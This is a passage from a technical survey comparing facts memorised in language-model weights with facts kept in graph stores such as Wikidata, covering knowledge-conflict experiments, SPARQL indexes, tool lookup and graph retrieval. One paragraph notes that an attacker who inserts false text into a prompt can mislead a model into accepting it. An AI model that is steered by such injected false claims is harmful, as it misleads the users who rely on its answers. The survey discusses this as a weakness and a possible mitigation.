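Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Each prompt stated something false, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked about it. On questions about capitals, the models gave the memorised answer in 30% of cases on average. Larger models gave memorised answers more often, partly because they knew more. Small models followed false statements about who wrote a book because they had never stored the right answer.

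Superficial changes to the prompt had large effects. Rewording the question changed the share of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points in one model. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the bare false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens supporting it, every model became more likely to accept the statement, by a median of 19 points. An unrelated paragraph about plant cells, placed between the statement and the question, raised acceptance from 29% to 93% in one 2.8-billion-parameter model, but the same kind of paragraph lowered acceptance in other models.

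Larger commercial models follow the prompt more consistently. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave five models 450 questions from PopQA, each with a sentence stating a wrong answer. In one condition, the sentence came before the question. In another, the model first answered from memory and then saw the sentence in the next message. In a third, which used 100 of the questions, the model was told to rely on its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer, in percent.

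| Model | Sentence alone | After its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99 | 85 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 84 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98 | 96 | 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85 | 73 | 51 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96 | 53 | 71 |

When instructed instead to use only the document, all five models gave the false answer every time. Instructions about which source to use affected the answers more than any other change in the study.

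Some of these answers did not replace correct ones, since without the false sentence GPT-5.5 had answered only 62% of the questions correctly and Claude 52%. But models also gave up correct answers. In another condition, one message reminded the model of its earlier answer and then gave the false sentence. GPT-5.5 still switched to the false answer on 98% of the questions it had originally answered correctly.

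How well known a fact was mattered most when the model had already given its own answer. Claude then switched to the false answer for 95% of the least-viewed subjects on Wikipedia but only 72% of the most-viewed ones, and GPT-5.5 behaved almost identically. This pattern is mostly useful for storing facts in the prompt, because the prompt has the most influence over little-known facts, which models recall least reliably from their weights.

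A prompt may be less likely to override what a model learned in training when the fact is one that changes over time. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a keynote paper, reports that a fact's changeability predicted resistance to the prompt more consistently than its popularity did. Changeable facts are the ones that most need updating, and contradictory dates or office-holders in the training data may make the model's response to a new version less predictable. Jeripity Venkata measured changeability by the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry and found no such effect. However, his questions were mostly about stable facts, such as who directed a film, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

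A model that accepts a corrected release date from the prompt will usually accept a false one too, so an attacker who can insert text into the prompt can mislead it. Instructing the three closed models to rely on stored knowledge prevented this in most cases, but it would also make them ignore genuine corrections, so someone still has to decide which source is right.

### Learning from the prompt and learning from training

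A model can more easily use facts in new ways when they are in its prompt than when it has just learned them by fine-tuning. In 2025, Lampinen and colleagues gave a model the same invented material either as fine-tuning data or in its prompt. The model generally did better on reversed facts and simple logical deductions when the material was in the prompt. The results on reversed questions in Wu and colleagues' rote-learning experiment also suggest this advantage.

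Training has to store a fact under a key before anyone has asked about it, which may be why reversed questions often fail. When a sentence linking two names is in the prompt, the question comes after it, and the sentence's keys and values are still available. Attention can then match either name and copy the other.

Lampinen and colleagues found that fine-tuning could support reversals when the facts were part of a larger structure of related knowledge. They also improved fine-tuning by having a model draw conclusions from the material in its prompt and adding those conclusions to the training data. Fine-tuning can therefore gain part of the prompt's advantage, but this requires generating and training on more text.

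Storing a graph in the weights worked better than putting it in the prompt for at least one kind of task, the path problems of Noroozizadeh and colleagues. Training arranged the nodes' vectors to reflect the whole graph, which a single pass over a list of edges in the prompt may not do.

When the relevant material fits in the context window, including all of it can also work better than selecting parts of it. *MINTEval* (2026) tested memory for facts in long histories where similar facts interfere with one another. With the full history in its prompt, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite correctly answered over 80% of questions about single facts, far more than systems that first retrieved passages or condensed the history into a separate memory. The model with the full history also did best on questions that combined several facts. Selection can leave out a line needed to answer the question.

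## How a graph store keeps and returns facts

A prompt has room for only a small part of a large knowledge graph. A graph store keeps the whole graph on disk, with a separate record for each fact, and reads only the records that a query needs. Its lookup speed depends on how it arranges the records.

### Identifiers and sorted copies

People and programs refer to entities by codes such as Q17738, which the store replaces with plain numbers. *Efficient SPARQL Autocompletion via SPARQL* (Bast, Kalmbach and colleagues, 2021) describes how QLever, an open-source graph store from the University of Freiburg, does this. QLever gives every subject, relation and object an 8-byte number, so a triple takes up 24 bytes. It stores the text "George Lucas" once, in a separate list of names, however many triples mention him.

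The store then sorts the triples. A list sorted by subject makes it easy to find everything about *Star Wars*, but not the triples that have George Lucas as their object. Graph stores therefore keep several copies of the list, called indexes, each sorted in a different order. The table shows three orders for the film triples, using names instead of numbers.

| Subject first | Relation first | Object first |
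|---|---|---|
| Star Wars, director, George Lucas | director, George Lucas, Star Wars | 1977, Star Wars, release year |
| Star Wars, release year, 1977 | director, George Lucas, The Phantom Menace | George Lucas, Star Wars, director |
| The Phantom Menace, director, George Lucas | release year, 1977, Star Wars | George Lucas, The Phantom Menace, director |

These three orders are enough for any query that gives one or two parts of a triple, because the known parts always come first in one of them. The matching triples are then stored next to each other in that index.

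To find them, the software can use binary search, which checks the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the answer, and repeats. For 46 million triples this takes at most 26 comparisons. Patel-Schneider reports in *Benchmarking SPARQL Engines on Wikidata Queries* that the full Wikidata graph had about 20 billion triples in October 2024. That is more than 400 times as many, but searching them takes at most 35 comparisons.

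### Querying the film triples

For the query (Star Wars, director, ?), the store searches the subject-first index and returns George Lucas. For the reverse query, (?, director, George Lucas), it searches the relation-first index and returns both films. The fact only has to be entered once to answer both queries, so the reversal curse doesn't arise. A query with only the relation, (?, director, ?), lists every film with its director.

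A join combines triples that share an entity. This query, in the standard query language SPARQL, asks for all films by the director of *Star Wars*:

```
SELECT ?film WHERE {
  wd:Q17738 wdt:P57 ?director .
  ?film wdt:P57 ?director .
}
```

The prefix `wd:` marks an entity and `wdt:` marks a relation. Words with a question mark are unknowns, and `?director` must have the same value in both lines. The store finds George Lucas with the first of these lines, then uses him as the known object in the second and returns *Star Wars* and *The Phantom Menace*. Replacing the SELECT line with `SELECT (COUNT(?film) AS ?number) WHERE {` returns 2 instead of the list.

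In *New Compressed Indices for Multijoins on Graph Databases*, Arroyuelo, Barisione and colleagues (2024) timed such queries on 959 million Wikidata triples. They chose queries that had timed out on Wikidata's own service and stopped each one after 1,000 results. With their best indexes, the median query with a single triple pattern took between 0.3 and 8 milliseconds, depending on how much they compressed the index.

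Joins between large relations can take far longer, because the store may build an intermediate table much bigger than the final answer. *Sparqloscope* (Bast, Kalmbach and colleagues, 2025) compared six stores on 7.9 billion Wikidata triples, with a limit of five minutes per query. The table gives times in seconds for three of them. Blazegraph runs Wikidata's official query service.

| Query | QLever | Virtuoso | Blazegraph |
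|---|---|---|---|
| Join two relations, small result | 0.35 | 1.5 | 171 |
| Join two relations, large result | 6.2 | 15.7 | failed |
| Chain of three relations | 7.0 | 36.2 | failed |
| Count items in many groups | 24.1 | failed | failed |
| Follow one relation any number of steps | 1.9 | failed | 280 |

QLever failed on 2% of the 105 test queries and Blazegraph on 59%. Bast and her colleagues develop QLever, but Patel-Schneider also found it the fastest in a separate comparison. On 298 example queries from Wikidata's service, QLever's median time was 0.10 seconds, compared with 0.51 for Blazegraph. The size of the graph hardly affects the time it takes to find a single fact, but it can greatly affect the time it takes to combine facts.

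### Changing and deleting a fact

A graph store can change a fact by removing one triple and adding another in each of its indexes. Large sorted files are quick to read but awkward to change. In 2021, QLever did not support updates, and building its Wikidata index from scratch took just under a day. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, the task tracker for Wikidata's software, QLever and Virtuoso can now both update their indexes in real time.

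Wikidata usually keeps the old value when a fact changes. After a city elects a new mayor, for example, an editor adds the new mayor with a start date, gives the previous one an end date, and marks the new entry as preferred. Wikidata's *Help:Ranking* describes three ranks: preferred, normal (the default) and deprecated. Queries with the wdt: prefix return the preferred values if there are any and the normal ones otherwise. A longer form of query returns every value with its dates, so users can also look up who was mayor in 2012.

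The deprecated rank is for values that were never right. In the *Mickey 17* example, it would suit 31 January 2025, an announced release date on which the film never opened. An old census figure keeps its normal rank because it was right for its year. Marking an error as deprecated also warns other editors not to add it again.

This system depends on editors using it correctly. If someone adds the new mayor but leaves the old one as the only preferred entry, the simple query returns only the old mayor. One editor complained on Wikimedia Phabricator that most new users don't notice the ranks, and that some delete statements they should have marked as deprecated.

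A bare triple has no place for dates, ranks or sources, so Wikidata gives each statement its own identifier. One triple links *Star Wars* to the statement about its release, and others link that statement to the date, the country and the rank. More triples record references, which show where the value came from. This is a large part of why about 117 million items produce some 20 billion triples. The extra triples also make queries harder to write. Bast and colleagues' 2021 example query, which asks for Meryl Streep's Oscars and the films she won them for, needs six lines of conditions.

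According to Patel-Schneider, new edits normally reach the official query service within seconds, although it sometimes falls behind when overloaded. When he compared the services in 2025, some public copies of the graph were a week or more out of date.

Deleting a triple removes it from all later answers, because every query reads the same records. One query can confirm that the triple is gone, whereas no finite set of questions can prove that a model has lost a fact. But Wikidata has separate relations for "capital" and "capital of", so deleting one triple can leave the same fact in another. According to Wikipedia's guide to deletion, removed text also stays in the public page history unless an administrator hides it, and Wikidata runs on the same software. Anyone who downloaded the data before the deletion still has the triple.

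### Storage on disk and in weights

The 46 million triples that He and colleagues trained into language models make a convenient comparison. With three 8-byte numbers per triple, one index takes

46,000,000 × 24 bytes ≈ 1.1 GB.

Three indexes take 3.3 GB, and the names of 10.5 million entities add roughly 0.3 GB if they average 30 bytes each. LLaMA-2 13B has 13 billion parameters of 2 bytes each, or 26 GB, which is about seven times the size of the indexes and names combined. It still fell nearly a fifth short of a full score on these triples.

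That doesn't show that a graph store packs facts more tightly. The 26 GB also hold everything else the model can do, and the triples needed less than a quarter of that space by the estimates in earlier sections. The next table compares space per triple, with the totals scaled to 46 million triples. The figures for Blazegraph, Jena and the compressed index come from Arroyuelo and colleagues.

| Store | Bytes per triple | Total |
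|---|---|---|
| Compressed index | 7.3 | 0.34 GB |
| Weights at 2 bits per parameter, objects only | 23 | 1.1 GB |
| One plain index | 24 | 1.1 GB |
| Three plain indexes | 72 | 3.3 GB |
| Blazegraph | 91 | 4.2 GB |
| Weights at Lu and colleagues' 67 parameters per triple | 134 | 6.2 GB |
| A version of Jena with all six orders | 169 | 7.8 GB |

Weights at their best measured capacity take up about as much space as one plain index, and Lu and colleagues' less favourable estimate is within the range of real graph stores. The compressed index is the most compact. It keeps only one column from each of three sorted copies and can reconstruct the other columns from these, so it takes up less space than an unsorted list of triples with 4-byte numbers, which needs 12 bytes per triple. In complete databases, the indexes for about 8 billion triples take up 149 GB in QLever and 684 GB in Jena, according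 to the conference slides for *Sparqloscope* (2025).

The difference in writing speed is much greater. The training run by He and colleagues used eight data-centre processors for about 300 hours. QLever loaded 170 times as many triples in about three hours on a single computer. A graph store also stores every triple after reading it once, whereas a model needs many exposures to each one.

### Exact keys and links

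Graph stores return facts reliably because they match identifiers exactly and keep each fact in its own record. Similar films therefore don't interfere with each other as they do in a model's weights. Any store with exact keys has this advantage, including a plain table. In Zahn and Chana's experiments, looking up simple records by subject and relation returned every drug measurement, although the records formed no graph.

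Many graph stores keep their data in tables. Arroyuelo and colleagues note that a graph can be treated as one table with three columns. Virtuoso stores its triples this way, translates SPARQL into SQL (the usual language for tables), and was still the second-fastest store in the 2025 comparison. *bikiDATA* (2026) describes a tool for exploring large graphs with DuckDB, an ordinary table database. *QuaQue* (2026) presents a system that keeps successive versions of a graph in a relational database. The system answered all three types of test query faster than Jena's own graph storage, but used more disk space.

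Links matter when the answer to one lookup is the key for the next. A search for films by the director of *Star Wars* first finds George Lucas and then looks up his films, so both triples must use the same identifier for him. Tables can share identifiers too, so linked records can be joined without graph software. The graph format makes it easier to link any entity to any other without planning a table for each relation. A short graph query can also follow paths of unknown length, such as those from an aircraft to its parts, the parts of those parts, and so on.

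Virtuoso failed on such paths in the 2025 tests, even on a smaller graph of 502 million triples, while QLever and another graph store, MillenniumDB, took seconds on Wikidata. Every store in the test failed on the path query with the largest result. Bast and colleagues attribute Virtuoso's failures to its table-based design. SQL can also express such searches with recursive queries, so the advantage lies in convenience and engineering.

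| Task | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Find a film's release year | Exact key |
| Correct a release year | Exact key and a separate record |
| List or count a director's films | Exact key and an index in the reverse direction |
| Find films by the director of *Star Wars* | Shared identifiers and a join |
| Find all parts at every level of an aircraft | Links and a path of any length |

Imperfect recall affects lists and counts most. In *Knowledge Bases and Language Models*, Suchanek and Luu give the example of a manufacturer that replaces its database of aircraft parts with a language model. If the model recalled each part with 99% probability, it would miss about 10,000 parts out of a million. If the errors were independent, even a list of 100 parts would be complete only 37% of the time. An exact store, even a plain table, returns every part that someone has entered.

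### Missing facts and empty answers

In the film example, the query counted two George Lucas films, but Lucas has directed six feature films. The query counted the store's records correctly. The other four films were missing from the store.

Real graphs have this problem too. Wikidata's *Glossary* warns that the presence of one statement doesn't imply that all similar statements are present, and that the software has no indicator of completeness. Editors can sometimes check a list against a recorded total, such as Wikidata's statement that the United States has 50 states, but most queries have no such total.

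An absent record therefore doesn't show that a statement is false. A search for people without a recorded spouse returns both people who never married and married people whose spouse nobody has entered. Wikidata lets editors state that a property has "no value" or that its value is unknown, but someone has to do this for each case. An absent record is more informative in a store that its owner keeps complete. If a part isn't on the manufacturer's full parts list for an aircraft, it is reasonable to conclude that the aircraft doesn't have it.

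Coverage is also uneven. In the data that He and colleagues selected from Wikidata, over 4 million of the 10.5 million entities occurred in only one or two triples, while about 530,000 occurred in more than 16. The full graph contains more facts about many of these entities, but the pattern resembles the long tail in language models. Unlike a model, though, a graph store can return any record it has about an obscure village as reliably as one about Paris.

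Coverage also depends on what volunteers choose to import. According to BigDATAwire (2025), Wikidata grew substantially in the late 2010s when it took in large amounts of data about journal articles. The Signpost (2026), a newspaper by and for Wikipedia's volunteers, reports that data from WikiCite, a project on scholarly references, made up a third of Wikidata's content. The query service now keeps this material in a separate graph to reduce the load on its software. A query that needs both graphs has to combine results from two services, which can be slow.

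### Errors, duplicates and software faults

Exact lookup returns a wrong record as reliably as a right one. Anyone can edit Wikidata, so query results can include a false birthplace entered as a joke until another editor notices it. References help people check a claim, but sources can be wrong, and by its own account Wikidata records whether a claim appears in a source, not whether it is correct.

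Identifiers can also cause errors. If two editors create separate entries for the same person, each entry may hold only some of the facts, and a join through one misses the rest. Editors can also mistakenly combine two people with the same name into one entry, perhaps with the birth date of one and the occupation of the other. Fixing either error requires deciding whom each entry refers to. Even when every James Smith has his own entry, a query that uses the wrong one returns an exact answer about a different man.

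Stricter rules can catch some errors. YAGO, a knowledge graph that Suchanek and others built from Wikidata and a shared vocabulary for websites, checks its facts against rules, such as one that nothing can be both a person and a place. In *On Language Models and Knowledge Bases*, Suchanek writes that YAGO has 50 million entities, less than half as many as Wikidata, and is provably consistent. A wrong birth year can still pass these checks if it breaks no rule. Suchanek and Luu accept that any knowledge base needs constant maintenance, because its facts may be wrong or out of date.

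The software can also return wrong or incomplete answers from correct records. In the 2025 tests by Bast and colleagues, Virtuoso cut results off at a million rows without warning. MillenniumDB gave wrong answers to almost all Wikidata queries that calculated with numbers, because large totals exceeded the range it could represent. Patel-Schneider found that all four stores in his comparison departed from the SPARQL standard in some way. Each store's result differed from the most common one on between 5 and 30 of the 298 example queries. A missing row in a long list is easy to overlook, so users may not notice when a "list all" query returns an incomplete list.

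Wikidata's official query service has had further trouble because it runs on Blazegraph, which nobody maintains any more. *New Database Back End for WDQS*, a Wikidata proposal to replace Blazegraph with QLever, reports about one serious incident a week and describes the service as close to the limit of what its present software can handle. This is a fault of an ageing program rather than of graph stores in general, but it restricts how fast the largest open graph can grow.

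### Knowledge that does not fit triples

A store can record a fact only if it has a relation for that kind of fact, such as "place of birth" or "external auditor". If no existing relation fits, editors must first agree on a new one and define what kind of value it takes. Data formats also restrict the values. According to a 2022 version of its glossary, Wikidata could not include an hour or minute in a date.

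Other knowledge is hard to divide into separate facts. Suchanek and Luu mention common sense about everyday objects, how things usually are, processes with several steps, causes and hypotheses. The fact that George Lucas directed *Star Wars* fits in one triple. An explanation of why the film changed how studios released films in summer would need many triples, and they would probably lose the qualifications and the order of the argument. A paragraph can express the whole explanation, and a language model can learn from it without anyone first choosing relations.

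Adding entities for events and statements lets a graph represent more of this material, but it also makes the graph larger and its queries more complicated, as Wikidata's dates and ranks do. A graph store has the greatest advantage for facts with clear entities, a stable relation and a definite value.

### The objection that a database does not learn

Comparing memorisation in a model with storage in a database may seem unfair, because a language model learns facts directly from text, while a database relies on people or programs to decide what each triple should contain, choose its identifiers and insert it. A comparison that starts from a finished graph leaves out this work, which is one of the hardest steps.

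The objection is right about acquiring facts. Suchanek points out that knowledge bases can be built by extracting facts from text, a step that Petroni and colleagues hoped language models could make unnecessary. The graph in their 2019 test lost points because the extraction program had missed or misread facts, not because lookup failed. A fair test of a graph built from documents should count those errors against it.

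The objection is weaker if memorising means keeping and returning facts, as it does in this comparison. The training data in He and colleagues' experiment was also a finished graph, so people had already selected and checked the facts for the model too. A graph store given the same triples would have returned all of them, while the model made errors. If an organisation already has its facts in records, as a manufacturer does with its parts, training a model on them adds another chance of error without saving the work of collecting them.

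## Connecting a language model to a graph store

A graph store gives exact answers, but only to queries that use its own identifiers, such as Q17738 for *Star Wars*, which few people know. A language model can translate everyday questions into these queries. The facts stay in the store, and the model has to find and read the right ones.

### From a question to an answer

Suppose a user asks "When did the first Star Wars film come out?" The system has to do four things:

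1. Resolve the entity. "The first Star Wars film" probably means the 1977 film, Q17738, but it could also mean *The Phantom Menace*, the first episode of the story.
2. Form the query. "Come out" corresponds to Wikidata's relation for release dates, P577, so the query is (Q17738, P577, ?).
3. Fetch the record. The store returns 25 May 1977.
4. Read the result. The model writes an answer based on the returned date.

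The chance of a right answer is the product of four success rates, each measured on the cases where the earlier steps succeeded. The percentages in this table are invented to illustrate the effect.

| Case | Resolve | Query | Fetch | Read | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect store | 95 | 90 | 100 | 98 | 84 |
| Store lacks one fact in ten | 95 | 90 | 90 | 98 | 75 |
| Perfect store, better queries | 95 | 99 | 100 | 98 | 92 |

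In the first case, the store introduces no errors, yet the system fails on about one question in six. If a question takes three separate lookups with the same rates, only 59% of the answers are right. Multiplying the rates can underestimate accuracy, because a model may know the answer anyway or retry after a failed query. But it can only retry if it notices the failure, which is easier when a badly formed query produces an error message than when a query about the wrong film returns a plausible date.

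Many systems don't write an exact query. *PersonalAI* (Menschikov, Evseev and colleagues, 2025) describes one that extracts names from the question, matches them to nodes and collects triples around those nodes. It then ranks the triples by similarity to the question and gives the model only the top few. The system doesn't need to know the right relation, but it can't guarantee a complete list, and the model has to pick out the relevant triple itself.

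Even when the store returns the right record, the model may not use it. The leading models in Jeripity Venkata's tests almost always followed a statement in the prompt, but *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) found less consistent behaviour when a tool's output contradicted a model's memory. GPT-4o relied on the tool 41.7% of the time and on its memory 41.9% of the time. Several smaller models relied on the tool less than 1% of the time.

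### A fixed-size model for any number of facts

The counting bound implies that a model that memorises facts needs more parameters as the number of facts grows. Houliston and colleagues proved that a model that looks facts up does not. They constructed a transformer with at most eight blocks, each with one attention layer and one feed-forward layer, that can answer questions about any number of people. Its parameter count grows at most in proportion to |A|², where |A| is the number of attributes, such as birthplace and occupation. The same weights work for every database, whereas a model that memorises needs different weights for each one.

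In their setting, every question consists of an opening, a name and an ending, and the attribute determines the opening and the ending. "Where was Thierry de Sienne born?" has the opening "Where was" and the ending "born?". The model must turn this into a request to find the birthplace for Thierry de Sienne. The construction works as follows:

1. Recognise the attribute. The model compares each token with the token in the same position of every known opening. For an opening of L tokens, a match counts 1/L, and a mismatch or a position past the end counts −2. The running total is exactly 1 only at the last token of the right opening. For "Where was", it goes from ½ to 1 and then drops to −1.
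2. Measure the name. The model takes the distance from the end of the opening to the question mark and subtracts the length of the ending.
3. Write the fixed part of the request, which the weights contain for each attribute.
4. Copy the name. Attention looks back by a fixed distance to the name's first token. Each new token moves the current position forward by one, so the same distance then leads to the second token, and so on to the end of the name.
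5. Close the request, wait for the value and copy it into the answer.

The weights contain the wording for each attribute but no facts about any particular person. The model's vectors also need room to mark which attribute the question is about. If their length is proportional to the number of attributes, |A|, the weight matrices have about |A|² entries.

The proof shows that suitable weights exist but doesn't show that training would find them. It also assumes that users phrase questions about a given attribute in only one way, that no question opening is part of another and that questions stay below a maximum length. Allowing ten wordings per attribute would raise the bound on the number of parameters a hundredfold if the construction treated each wording as a separate attribute.

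The database must also be complete and correct, and list people under exactly the names that users type, so entity resolution isn't needed and every lookup returns the right fact. The paper's later title, *Tool use is provably more scalable than in-weight memory*, is therefore accurate about the number of facts, but the proof doesn't establish how large a model must be to understand freely worded questions.

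### Learning to look up

Houliston and colleagues then trained small models from scratch on their invented people. Some models had to answer from memory, while others had to query a database first. Those answering from memory needed the 8.14 parameters per fact mentioned earlier, plus a fixed overhead of roughly 5,000, or about 87,000 parameters for 10,000 facts. For models using the database, the required size also rose at first but levelled off after about 1,000 facts.

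When tested on new databases, the database models trained on fewer than about 1,000 facts did worse than a program that always gives the same answer. They had memorised their training examples, even though those examples showed them how to use the database. Models trained on more facts learned the general rule for writing a request, which also worked for people who weren't in their training data. The threshold of about 1,000 facts applies to these tiny models and this data, and it could be lower or higher for other models.

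In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned six existing models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters on between 500 and 50,000 facts, until each recalled at least 95% of them. They measured general ability with HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text. Models that learned to use the database kept almost the same scores, however many facts it held. Models that memorised the facts lost ability, especially the small ones, and even the larger ones declined beyond about 10,000 facts. Memorising also changed the probabilities models gave to words in unrelated text much more than learning to use the database did.

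The database models learned the request format in fewer than 20 training steps regardless of the number of facts, while memorising took longer as the number of facts grew. The database models therefore had less training in which to forget. Their training was also slightly unstable, and stopping early helped protect their general ability. However, much of the damage from memorising came early in training, so the extra steps spent memorising don't fully explain the difference.

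Limited capacity can't be the main cause of the losses, though Houliston and colleagues attribute them partly to it. At 7.8 bits each, 50,000 facts come to 390,000 bits. At Allen-Zhu and Li's rate, even the smallest model could hold about 270 million bits, nearly 700 times as much. Interference between new and old facts is a better explanation, as it was in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments. If interference is the cause here, their self-distillation method might narrow the gap.

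These experiments support external lookup in general, not graphs in particular. The database was a SQLite table with one row per person, and no question required following a link from one person to another.

### Writing queries for Wikidata

Real graphs have thousands of relations, and users phrase their questions freely. Gashkov, Perevalov and colleagues (2025), in *SPARQL Query Generation with LLMs*, tested how well models cope with this and how much they rely on identifiers they have memorised. They gave 11 open models with 7 to 123 billion parameters questions such as "Who developed Skype?" and asked for a SPARQL query. There were three versions of each prompt:

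- The first had only the question and the name of the graph, Wikidata.
- The second also listed the identifiers the query needed, such as Q40984 for Skype and P178 for "developer".
- The third replaced these with random codes, such as 6211 and 1548, and didn't mention Wikidata. After the model had written its query, software put the real identifiers back.

The table shows the percentage of questions from QALD-9-plus, a widely used test, for which the query returned exactly the right answer.

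| Model | No identifiers | Real identifiers | Random codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large | 6 | 61 | 46 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1 | 56 | 50 |
| Mistral-Small | 1 | 52 | 33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3 | 40 | 35 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 24 | 8 |

When the models weren't given identifiers, they almost always failed. Mistral-Large wrote valid SPARQL for 447 of 471 questions, but only 30 of its queries gave the right answer, evidently because it could not produce the correct identifiers. A system that connects a model to a graph therefore needs a search tool that supplies them.

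The difference between the last two columns shows how much the models relied on having seen Wikidata before. With random codes, the larger Qwen model lost 6 percentage points and Mistral-Large lost 15, while the smallest model in the table lost two-thirds of its correct answers. Some models wrote real Wikidata identifiers that the prompt had hidden, such as P2067, the code for mass, in a query about Jupiter's moons. Still, the best models kept most of their accuracy, so memorised codes explain only part of their success on this test.

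Familiar codes may also help a model get the direction of a relation right. A model that recognises P178 may know that the relation leads from a product to its developer, while a random code with the label "developer" doesn't show the direction. An organisation with a private graph could explain such conventions in the prompt.

Results were much worse on MCWQ, a rarely used test whose questions often combine several conditions. The best model answered 24 of 155 questions with real identifiers, and no model answered more than two with random codes. Gashkov and colleagues conclude that models had memorised material from the popular test. They reworded 140 MCWQ questions in better English, but this hardly helped, so awkward language doesn't explain the poor results. However, questions with more conditions also need more complicated queries, so the gap between the two tests could reflect query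 difficulty as well as memorisation.

In the two versions with codes, the prompt contained every entity and relation from the correct query, so the scores apply only when entity resolution has worked perfectly. But the models were small or compressed to 4-bit weights, had one attempt per question and were old by late 2026. Current models probably do better, especially if they can run a query and correct it.

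### Graph retrieval and text retrieval

The usual alternative to a graph is to search ordinary documents. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software finds passages similar to the question and puts them in the prompt. GraphRAG methods also use a graph to choose what to retrieve. A language model often builds this graph by extracting entities and relations from the documents, so the graph can contain extraction errors.

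*When to use Graphs in RAG* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on medical guidelines and pre-20th-century novels. GPT-4o-mini answered the questions in every set-up. The accuracy scores below combine factual agreement with similarity in meaning to the reference answer, so they aren't percentages of right answers.

| Method | Simple facts, novels | Simple facts, medical | Complex questions, novels | Complex questions, medical |
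|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text search with reranking | 60.9 | 64.7 | 42.9 | 58.6 |
| HippoRAG2 (graph) | 60.1 | 66.3 | 53.4 | 62.0 |
| LightRAG (graph) | 58.6 | 63.3 | 49.1 | 61.3 |
| Microsoft GraphRAG (graph) | 49.3 | 38.6 | 50.9 | 47.0 |

Text search answered simple factual questions about as well as the best graph method and much better than Microsoft's graph method. A single passage usually contains the whole answer to these questions, so links add little. Graphs helped most with complex questions about the novels, where the evidence is scattered across the text. HippoRAG2 provided this benefit using about 1,000 tokens per question, hardly more than plain text search, while LightRAG and Microsoft's method needed at least ten times as many.

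The extra material that graphs bring in is often irrelevant. On the same benchmark, *LinearRAG* (2025), which proposes a competing method, reports relevance scores of 37–55% for the context that existing graph methods retrieved and 63% for plain RAG. Some published gains for graphs may also be overstated. *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?* (2025) found that earlier evaluations used biased automatic judges and questions poorly related to the documents. With both problems reduced, three graph methods improved on text retrieval much less than their original results suggested.

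Even a curated graph can fail to help, so errors in automatically built graphs can't explain every disappointing result. In *Is GraphRAG Needed?*, Chen, Razkenari and colleagues (2026) used a medical graph of 129,000 entities and 8.1 million relations, with a text description of each entity. A typical question asks for a gene that meets three conditions, such as its location in the cell and the processes it takes part in. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the answers. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the first entity it named was correct.

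| What the model could use | First entity correct |
|---|---|
| Text descriptions | 61.5 |
| Text descriptions with each entity's direct relations added | 69.7 |
| Curated graph only | 13.8 |
| Text and a graph built automatically from it | 56.0 |
| Text and the curated graph | 64.2 |
| Agent with text search | 68.8 |
| Agent with text search and the curated graph | 60.6 |

An agent here is a model that decides what to search for and can search repeatedly. The best result came from simply adding each entity's relations to its text description. The model therefore didn't need a graph store to benefit from the relations.

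Giving the agent access to the graph lowered its score. Text search had already found 83.8% of the correct entities, and the graph raised this only to 84.2% while nearly doubling the tokens used per question, from 237,000 to 466,000. When Chen and colleagues removed duplicates and wrote the relations more compactly, the agent with the graph scored 64.2%, about the same as the text-only agent with similar changes. The original gap between the two agents was only nine of 109 questions, so the evidence that the graph did harm is weak, but there is no sign that it helped.

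The very low score for the graph alone is due more to how the system searched it than to graphs themselves. The system matched names in the question to nodes and took up to 100 paths of at most two steps from each. Entities have more than 60 links on average, so there can be thousands of such paths from a node, and most of them never reached the model. A graph query could instead state all three conditions and return only the genes that meet them. Neither this study nor the one by Xiang and colleagues had the model write such queries, so their results provide little evidence about listing and counting, the tasks at which graph stores are strongest.

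Chen and colleagues also measured failures in the last step, reading the result. In one set-up, the retrieved material contained 83.5% of the correct entities, but the model named only 47.9%. The entities it missed tended to come much later in the prompt. Retrieving more material can therefore improve the fetch step but make the reading step worse.

### Models trained to look facts up

In all of these systems, the model has already memorised many facts before anyone connects it to a store. In *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) instead tried to keep facts out of the weights from the start. They had a language model mark the facts in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia text and insert a database lookup before each one. In a sentence about Napoleon's birth, for example, a lookup for (Napoleon, birth date) and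 the returned value, 15 August 1769, now come just before the date in the original text. The marked facts form a database of 54.6 million triples.

The training loss leaves out the values that the database returns:

L = −Σₜ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where mₜ is 0 for tokens of a returned value and 1 for all others. The model isn't trained to predict the date before the lookup supplies it. It learns to write the lookup and then to copy the date into the sentence.

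The next table compares models on three tests. FactScore is the percentage of statements in generated biographies that a trusted source supports. In T-REx, a model completes a fact, and in PopQA, it answers questions about long-tail facts.

| Model | FactScore | T-REx | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, 382 million parameters | 14.0 | 52.0 | 22.7 |
| Lookup training, 382 million parameters | 31.9 | 58.1 | 50.8 |
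| The same model without its database | 12.8 | 38.5 | not reported |
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion parameters | 34.0 | 60.5 | 29.2 |

With its database, the small model came close to one 18 times its size on the first two tests and did far better on long-tail facts. It also did as well as the ordinary version on five tests of language understanding. Zhao and colleagues found that moving a larger share of facts to the database improved factual accuracy without harming language understanding.

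Without the database, the model still completed 38.5% of the T-REx facts. Some of these may be guesses, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge stays in the weights. Even with the database, the model got about half of the PopQA questions wrong. One likely reason is that the lookups search for names and relations with similar wording instead of using unique identifiers, so they lose some of the exactness that makes a graph store reliable.

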